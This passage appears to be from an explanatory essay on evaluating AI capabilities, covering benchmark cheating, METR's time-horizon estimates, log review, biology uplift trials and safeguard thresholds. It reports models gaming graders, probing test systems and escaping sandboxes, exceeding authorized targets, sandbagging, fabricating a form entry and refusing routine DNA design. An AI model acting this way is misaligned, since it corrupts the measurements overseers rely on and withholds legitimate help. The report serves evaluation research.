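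People confirmed each of these cases, but the search may have missed others. The averages also hide differences between models and between tasks. According to CAISI, o4-mini did all the grader gaming found on SWE-bench Verified, on five of 498 tasks (1%). On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so the higher rate there reflects weaknesses in the test as well as the models' habits. Attempts were much more common than successes. On Cybench, every model tried to guess an answer at least once, and no guess was right.

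The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat instead. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. Models looked for solutions online, attacked systems that were not part of the test, or probed the test software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI attributes to differences in training. In one case, a setup mistake by staff made a task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to reach AISI's testing systems that it set off a security alert.

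A failed attempt to cheat does not raise a score, and AISI believes its reviewers have caught every successful attempt in its published results. Asking the models would not have been enough to catch the cheating. When questioned afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps sometimes because they had misunderstood the rules.

The rules are not always clear. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges faults in the instructions CAISI gave to models. On Cybench, CAISI had not prohibited models from looking up solutions. On CVE-Bench, it had prohibited them from looking up any further information, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code and CAISI thought it reasonable for models to do the same. Whatever the instructions, a model that copies an answer has not shown that it can solve the task,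 but it has disobeyed only if the instructions prohibited copying.

### How capable was GPT-5.6 Sol?

Cheating in 0.2% of runs hardly changes a benchmark score, but frequent cheating that occurs mainly on the hardest tasks can ruin a measurement. This happened in June 2026, when the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their times show how long each task is. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. With t for the human time and h for the time horizon,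 the curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person that long.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

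| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years.

An invented example with ten runs at each task length shows how one set of logs can produce such different answers:

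| Human time | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed honestly | Success rate if cheating is failure | If those runs are left out | If cheating is success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, and doing so here puts the horizon between 4 and 16 hours. That estimate is too low if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved, perhaps because cheating was quicker.

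Counting cheating as success assumes the opposite and credits the model with tasks it never did. In the example, the success rate never falls to 50%, so the horizon must be longer than the longest task, but its exact value can't be estimated from the data. METR had the same difficulty, since it considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

Leaving out the runs where the model cheated gives a horizon of 16 hours, but this assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the estimate is too high. Leaving out these runs also leaves little evidence, with four runs on 16-hour tasks and one on a 64-hour task. METR lost all its data for several of its most informative long tasks this way, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide.

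The two extreme treatments show only that the invented model would have solved between two and eight out of ten 16-hour tasks if it had not cheated. No scoring method can narrow that range. The testers would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, and even then they might miss some cheating.

METR therefore endorsed none of the three figures. It relied mostly on evidence outside the test, namely other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that METR's usual method would have put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had a right to review its post, but said this had not changed its conclusions.

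The model's rate of cheating could also vary. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the prompts in its harness can affect it. Training can probably change it much more. In a later test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when tasks were difficult or impossible, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

Time horizons are imprecise even without cheating. METR (2026) wrote in January that the error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human task times, which METR treats as exact. Some of these times rest on only a few attempts or on a guess. A consistent error in them as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the rate at which horizons double changed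 by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Equal ratios of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. A tenfold increase in time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

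METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update also included open-ended work that no program can score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. People have to judge such work, which is slow, but models cannot get credit by fooling an automatic scorer.

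### Reviewing every log

Reading logs can also show that a score is too low. In an earlier study, AISI reviewed 6,390 logs of nine models on security puzzles and found that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score was weak evidence of whether it could have solved those puzzles.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should routinely review logs. They demonstrate this on a test in which agents serve an airline's customers, where 25 of the 50 tasks turned out to be faulty. In some, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy, and others had ambiguous instructions or errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average for 13 models on the usual score, the share of tasks an agent completes five times out of five, from 20.8% to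 40.0%.

By these averages, the models consistently passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. This figure may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers began by looking for faults in tasks that nearly every model failed. Faults that let a model pass when it shouldn't would have been harder to find that way.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better tests is not enough, because nobody can foresee every loophole an agent will discover. Looking only at results is not enough either, because a test is supposed to predict what a system will do elsewhere, and a loophole in one test's scoring program probably won't exist anywhere else. Finding a clever way round a problem may well be a sign of ability, and whether a system that succeeds by a forbidden route is still dangerous is a separate question.

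The hardest objection is that the AI models used to check the logs make mistakes too. Evaluators rely on them to read most logs because a single one can run to a million tokens. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task. This is reasonable for cheating that leaves visible traces, such as a command that searches the internet, but less reasonable for deciding whether a derivation is sound. When Ren and colleagues replaced one of their three judges with a weaker model, agreement with the experts fell. In one solution, a model wrote that it had shown by exhaustive checking that a number was prime. The AI judge accepted this, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

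CAISI uses several reviewing models because their disagreements often reveal an unclear rule. CAISI found that the models made fewer mistakes when given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. People then confirm what the models find.

People also need to read some of the logs that the models passed as clean. If reviewers read 100 of these, chosen at random, and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that the models missed cheating in fewer than 3% of the logs they passed. With 10,000 such logs, that still allows for nearly 300 missed cases. Checks like this don't require an endless series of checkers, but the reviewers must be able to recognize cheating.

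### Looking inside the network

Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, so researchers also examine the calculations inside the model.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known early example. The researchers mapped which parts of a picture most influenced an image classifier. One classifier recognized horses well, but for many pictures the map highlighted a small tag in a bottom corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this tag. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer reported a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier reported one. These edits confirmed what the maps had suggested, that the classifier relied on the tag. A neural network trained on the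 same pictures scored similarly on horses but did not depend on the tag.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one.

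The method is narrow, but the model had not simply memorized this sum. The part that handled the last digit also became active in quite different texts, for example when the model had to work out the year a journal volume appeared. Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unfamiliar method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). Three medium-sized models represented numbers as points on a spiral and added them by something like turning the hands of a clock.

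As with Deep Blue's search, it is useful to ask where either method will fail. A method that combines a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit should work for two-digit numbers, but it would need something more to get the middle digits of a long sum right. Evaluators can test this with longer numbers.

These explanations cover small pieces of behaviour, and researchers usually find them by looking for something specific, as Liu and colleagues did with the law of gravity. Nobody can yet tell from a model's internal activity during a months-long mathematical project whether its ability is general. For now, the method works best for checking whether a model uses a particular shortcut that evaluators already suspect.

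## Trials of practical use outside the test

A model can answer a question correctly and by a sound method, yet not help the user get anything done. Researchers can run a randomized trial to measure how much the model helps. They randomly assign people to work with or without it, then compare how many in each group succeed. The difference between the groups is called the model's uplift. Random assignment matters because people who chose to use the model might do better only because they were keener or more skilled.

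A model may score very well on a benchmark and still provide little uplift, because most jobs include steps that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose a job has three steps, and people who use only the internet complete them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, they finish the job 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9% of the time. A model that makes success on the first step certain raises this to 10%. It would get a perfect score on a benchmark of the first step, but a trial of the whole job would find an uplift of one percentage point.

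### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In early 2025, AI models began to beat experts on biology benchmarks. One such benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks practical questions about laboratory problems. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Many people worried that such models could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, but nobody knew whether good answers would enable a beginner to do the laboratory work.

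Righetti joined the research nonprofit Active Site to find out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial, which is much larger than earlier public studies of its kind, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI models. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

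Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. The tasks used low-risk materials to simulate steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

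| Task | Succeeded with AI models | Succeeded with internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

Before the trial, the researchers chose the measure in the last row as the main outcome. Four people with models and five without completed the whole sequence, so the trial found no sign that models helped beginners do so. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

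The rest of the evidence slightly favors access to AI. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest gain fits the data best, but a small loss is also possible, and a tripling is unlikely. People with access to AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

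Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At each step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the group with models succeeded. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist. When the researchers instead analysed how far each person got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models had helped, depending on the task.

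### Beginners at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied beginners doing biology tasks that required no hands-on lab work. Participants worked on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, typically did one coding task each, with or without models.

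Models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted beginners as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without a model.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The beginners' scores come from at most ten people, though each answered more than one question. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison does not show that a beginner with a model knows more virology than an expert.

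Models helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long design task, on which people scored 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the main method, which left less for a model to add. They had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, and models refused some requests, so this result is hard to interpret.

Models working alone often outscored beginners using models. They scored 49% on a molecular biology test, compared with 25% for assisted beginners, and 61% on a set of laboratory questions called LAB-Bench, compared with 42%. But on the biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, assisted beginners scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted online in full, which may have contributed to the assisted beginners' lead.

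### Why the results differ

Models released at about the same time beat most virologists on a test and greatly improved beginners' work at a computer, but had no clear effect on beginners' success in a laboratory.

Part of the explanation is that so few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that when only about 6% succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Someone who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should still give the doubling a probability of about 40%. The actual counts of four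 and five are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling than the lack of significance alone.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants would finish with models and 12% without, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial was large enough to rule out a gain of that size, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

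Twelve people with models succeeded at assembling DNA, compared with 14 without. Low numbers cannot explain why the models helped so little with this task. Many observers blamed a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get from experience and find hard to put into words. The original count seemed to support them, since 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials for this task had asked for the right pieces of DNA, yet only 12 succeeded.

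In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published a different count. Many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. The researchers checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt:

| Stage | People with AI models |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
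| Succeeded | 12 |

More than half of those who requested materials therefore made the wrong choice at a step they could have done entirely at a computer, and transcripts show that the models often gave them bad advice. Among those who chose correctly, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of those with only the internet.

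This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work. Better advice on this one task would also have had a limited effect on the main result, since only 18% of the group produced the virus, which was necessary to finish the core sequence. Still, the new count shows that wrong answers caused some of the failures that observers had blamed on poor manual skill.

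Lack of practical skill must explain some of the rest, since 17 people chose correctly and still failed. But it was not an obstacle in every task. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it hard. More than half of the internet-only group managed it, and the evidence that models helped is strongest for this task.

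People may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used models more were not clearly better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence because someone who is stuck may ask more questions. The computer study provides better evidence. It required no manual skill, and models alone still often outperformed the people using them, so beginners evidently missed some of the help the models could provide. But beginners in the computer study still gained a lot from models, so poor use alone cannot explain the laboratory result.

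It is hard to separate the effects of poor use from those of poor answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models gave much less reliable advice when the prompts were poor, so the same mistake can come partly from the user and partly from the model. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Prior experience made no detectable difference to how much models helped people grow cells, but nearly everyone in the trial had so little experience that this result hardly tests the idea.

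A further trial could separate these explanations by giving a third group correct instructions written by an expert. If that group also failed, the obstacle would be practical skill. If it succeeded where people with models did not, the obstacle would be the model's advice or how people obtained it. A fourth group could have a skilled person question the model for them, which would help distinguish between those two.

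The Virology Capabilities Test may still be a good measure of whether a model can answer hard questions about laboratory problems, even if beginners ask different questions or cannot act on the answers. To discredit it, someone would have to show that high-scoring models fail on new questions of the same sort. But high scores on the test were never evidence of uplift, because nobody had compared people with and without the models.

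### What has changed since 2025

The models in both studies are old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Better advice makes this plausible, but only another trial can show whether beginners would succeed more often. Active Site plans to repeat its study.

Such trials are slow. Righetti writes that preparing his took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, between his figures for two well-known biology benchmarks. He proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every new model. He also warns that a trial may underestimate a model if participants are still learning to use it, or if other people later build tools that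 make it more useful. The trial could also overestimate a model, because participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, as they would in a real attempt.

For 2026 models, the evidence comes mostly from tests without human users. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. AI agents, like beginners, can therefore use a model's knowledge poorly. However, the criteria were based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent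 might lose marks for a different but reasonable choice.

Other tests involve real experiments or realistic data. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio to have GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds. This tests the value of the model's ideas in a real laboratory, but it cannot show how far a beginner would get. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026, partly because the tidy charts in existing benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of raw results. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience to the beginners in the trial. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in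 the laboratory.

### One long run in the real world

Evaluators can also give an AI agent a long, realistic task and study closely what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use the name "open-world evaluations" for tests that have most of these features:

- The agent works with real services or customers instead of in a closed test environment.
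- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only one or a few tasks.
- People may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability being tested.
- The evaluators judge the result mainly by reading the logs.

In their own example, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the forms, certificates and privacy policy that Apple requires than in the programming. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

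People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms instead of asking for a real one. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. A test that recorded only Apple's approval would have missed all of this.

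Benchmarks may underestimate an agent that gets stuck on something trivial, such as a CAPTCHA. An open-world evaluation avoids this by letting a person solve the CAPTCHA, but the evaluators must then decide which kinds of help count against the agent. This kind of evaluation also has no comparison group. Kapoor and colleagues showed that an agent could publish an app almost by itself, but they did not measure how much more people could publish with its help.

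A single successful run is also weak evidence of reliability. It cannot rule out a 5% success rate with more than 95% confidence, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of succeeding on its only attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation because they want early warning of what agents can do under favourable conditions. They do not recommend using such runs to rank models.

It may also be unclear what a success means. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler for about $20,000. A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics said that a competent engineer would have written a better compiler. Both could be right, since the project was good evidence that agents can keep working productively on a long, well-specified task but weaker evidence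 that they produce professional-quality software. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to state which ability a test measures and what a success would show.

They also published the full logs of the app experiment so others can check their conclusions. Repeating the experiment exactly would be harder because Apple may change its review process, and a future agent with internet access could read how the first one succeeded.

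## How dangerous-capability evaluations should treat a solved task

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do serious harm or help someone do it, so whether the system has a general ability is secondary. A program that could only break into hospital networks would be very dangerous, even though we would learn little about intelligence from it. A model that knows more virology than most virologists may add little danger if its users can't do the laboratory work, as the Active Site trial suggested about beginners using 2025 models.

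### Shortcuts that would work in a real attack

A shortcut reduces the danger only if it would also fail where someone might use the system to cause harm. Suppose evaluators set an agent to break into 100 simulated servers, each hiding a secret string, with these invented results:

| What the agent did | Servers | Would it work in a real attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Found a weakness that nobody had published | 15 | Yes |
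| Looked up a published exploit for a known weakness and ran it | 15 | Yes, if the owner has not installed the fix |
| Copied the string from a write-up of the same puzzle | 15 | No |
| Escaped from the test environment and took the string from the scoring computer | 5 | Not in this form, but a similar escape might |
| Failed | 50 | |

The agent got the string on half the servers, but that figure is not useful because it includes strings copied from published solutions, which would not exist for a real break-in that has not happened yet. Evaluators should use 15% to judge whether the agent can discover new weaknesses, and about 30% to estimate the share of servers it could break into, if real owners leave weaknesses unrepaired as often as the test assumes.

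Evaluators should report the five escapes separately in the results, because getting out of a closed system and into a protected computer is just the sort of skill a security test is meant to measure. An agent that does this against instructions has also shown that instructions alone will not contain it. Most evaluators would call the escapes cheating and might discard the runs, which would lose this evidence.

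METR gave three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of counting cheating. Tests for dangerous capabilities could go further and report each kind of cheating separately. A single figure may exaggerate the danger if it counts all cheating as success, because it mixes copied answers with break-ins, or hide the danger if it counts all cheating as failure.

As in the search for proofs, repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If an agent gets into a server on 5% of its attempts, 20 quick, independent attempts give it a 64% chance of getting in. This is harder to do when each attempt takes weeks, as it may for someone trying to grow a virus.

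### What each mistake costs

Evaluators can make two mistakes: restricting a harmless system, or leaving a dangerous one unguarded. The costs are seldom equal. Let p be the probability that the system is capable of the harm, H the harm to expect from a capable system without safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards work perfectly, they are worth having when:

p × H > C, or p > C/H

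If the safeguards cost one twentieth of H, they are justified when the probability that the system has the ability is above 5%. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, the system that solved the task and then failed the follow-up test still had an 11% chance of having the ability. A scientist would conclude that the system probably lacks it, but if the ability were dangerous, a safety team with these costs should keep the safeguards on.

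That system started at 10%, above the 5% threshold, so the safeguards were justified before anyone tested it. Only a result that could push the probability below 5% could have changed the decision. One failure on the follow-up test was not enough, because it divided the odds by 9 and they had to fall by a factor of about 21. Two independent failures would have lowered the probability to 1.4%, but if a badly built harness caused the first failure, it would probably cause the second as well.

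Real safeguards also let some harm through. If they prevent only half of it, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%, and the system at 11% is barely above it. The threshold is also higher for more drastic measures. Withholding a useful model might lose benefits worth half of H, and would then make sense only above 50%. The same evidence can therefore justify filtering questions about weapons without justifying withholding the model.

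There is a good case against setting the bar very low, because filters obstruct legitimate work. Some results in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) illustrate this. The benchmark gave AI agents three computer tasks that lie on a possible path to a hazardous DNA sequence. One was to design short pieces of DNA that join into a longer one, a technique molecular biologists use routinely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused half of these requests and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58%.

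One company's restrictions may also prevent little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. Another ABC-Bench task was to disguise DNA orders to get past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous ones. GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models refused every request, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models that anyone can download attempted nearly all of them. These results are as much an argument for common rules across companies as an argument against safeguards.

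False alarms can also damage evaluators' credibility. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test raises the alarm for 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. Only about a quarter of its alarms are real. With a 5% bar, evaluators should still act on every alarm, but people may start ignoring them after the third or fourth. Scott Alexander has the opposite worry, that nothing an AI system does seems alarming once it has done it. Evaluators can guard against both reactions by publishing a test's expected rate of false alarms along with its results, and by presenting an alarm as a reason for precautions and further tests.

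### Ruling danger out and establishing it

A test designed to rule out danger uses a task that is easier than causing the harm, such as answering written questions about laboratory problems. Nearly any dangerous system could do this task, so a system that fails is probably safe. A pass is only weak evidence of danger, because many harmless systems can do the task too.

A test designed to show that a system is dangerous resembles the harmful task as closely as evaluators can safely make it. Hardly any harmless system can pass, but a dangerous one may fail because the task is long or the harness is poor. The table gives invented figures for both tests, starting from a 10% probability that the system is dangerous.

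| Purpose of the test | Dangerous systems that pass | Harmless systems that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling danger out | 99% | 60% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Establishing danger | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6% |

If the bar for using safeguards is a 5% probability that the system is dangerous, failing the easy test is a good reason to leave them off, but failing the hard test isn't, because the probability is still 6%. Passing the easy test puts the probability at 15%, which justifies safeguards but would be a poor basis for announcing that the system is dangerous.

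Shortcuts weaken the easy test much less than the hard one. On the easy test, they cause false alarms by helping harmless systems pass, but a failure is still just as reassuring. On the hard test, one good shortcut can make a pass worthless as evidence.

The easy test, by contrast, stops working when capable systems fail it, perhaps because they had too few attempts or lacked a tool. If only 80% of dangerous systems passed instead of 99%, a system that failed would still have a 5.3% probability of being dangerous, which is too high to rule the danger out. A model that underperformed on purpose would undermine the test in the same way, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can sometimes do this when told to.

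Refusals cause a similar problem, as they did on AISI's security puzzles. Liu and colleagues excluded refusals from the scores instead of counting them as failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78% on the task of disguising DNA orders, compared with an average of 22% for human experts, and the models that refused may be just as capable.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic had to act on an uncertain result in May 2025, when it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. The company's policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model needed stronger safeguards unless the company had shown the model to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

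Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, had been far enough below the threshold for stronger safeguards that it did not need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on safe tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that some outside testers thought it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold. It said that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger safeguards, so it applied them and reserved the right to remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection.

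The safeguards included filters for a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic accepted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate requests and would require moderately more computing power. These drawbacks are small compared with the harm of a successful biological attack, so the decision was reasonable even if Opus 4 was probably below the threshold. Waiting for a definite answer would also have been slow, because a model's status takes longer to determine as it gets closer to the threshold.

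But the trials behind such decisions can be noisy. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) compiles the published results of nine evaluations of harmful tasks. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without a model. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that trial was 1.5, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's earlier report on the same model had given a significant ratio of 2.1. Four of the nine evaluations gave no figure for the effect.

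### What the companies' thresholds ask

Vaccaro and colleagues report that OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to beginners creating biological threats. In 2025, Anthropic asked whether a model would "significantly help" people use such weapons. Google promised in its 2025 framework to track help with "high impact cyber attacks". OpenAI's word "counterfactual" most clearly calls for comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

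None of these phrases specifies a test result, so the companies use different tasks, scoring rules and reporting styles, and a pass at one cannot be compared with a pass at another. Vaccaro and colleagues think this prevents the field from building on its own results.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now treats new kinds of chemical and biological weapons separately from known ones. For the new kinds, a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The baseline for comparison, given in a footnote, is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

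Using a fixed year as the baseline for comparison is a useful precaution. If each new model makes success 1.3 times as likely as its predecessor did, no release looks very alarming compared with the one before it, but five releases together make success 3.7 times as likely.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This argument can draw on logs, trials and the state of the safeguards, which a benchmark score leaves out. But under this approach, solving a task has no fixed consequence. Anthropic also acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge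 the arguments.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can depend on a trend instead of a test. A company whose models speed up the development of better models could reach all its other thresholds very quickly. One way to meet this threshold is for AI to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, with automation a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

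Twice as fast means two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, a year's progress at double the rate is equivalent to multiplying it by 81. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

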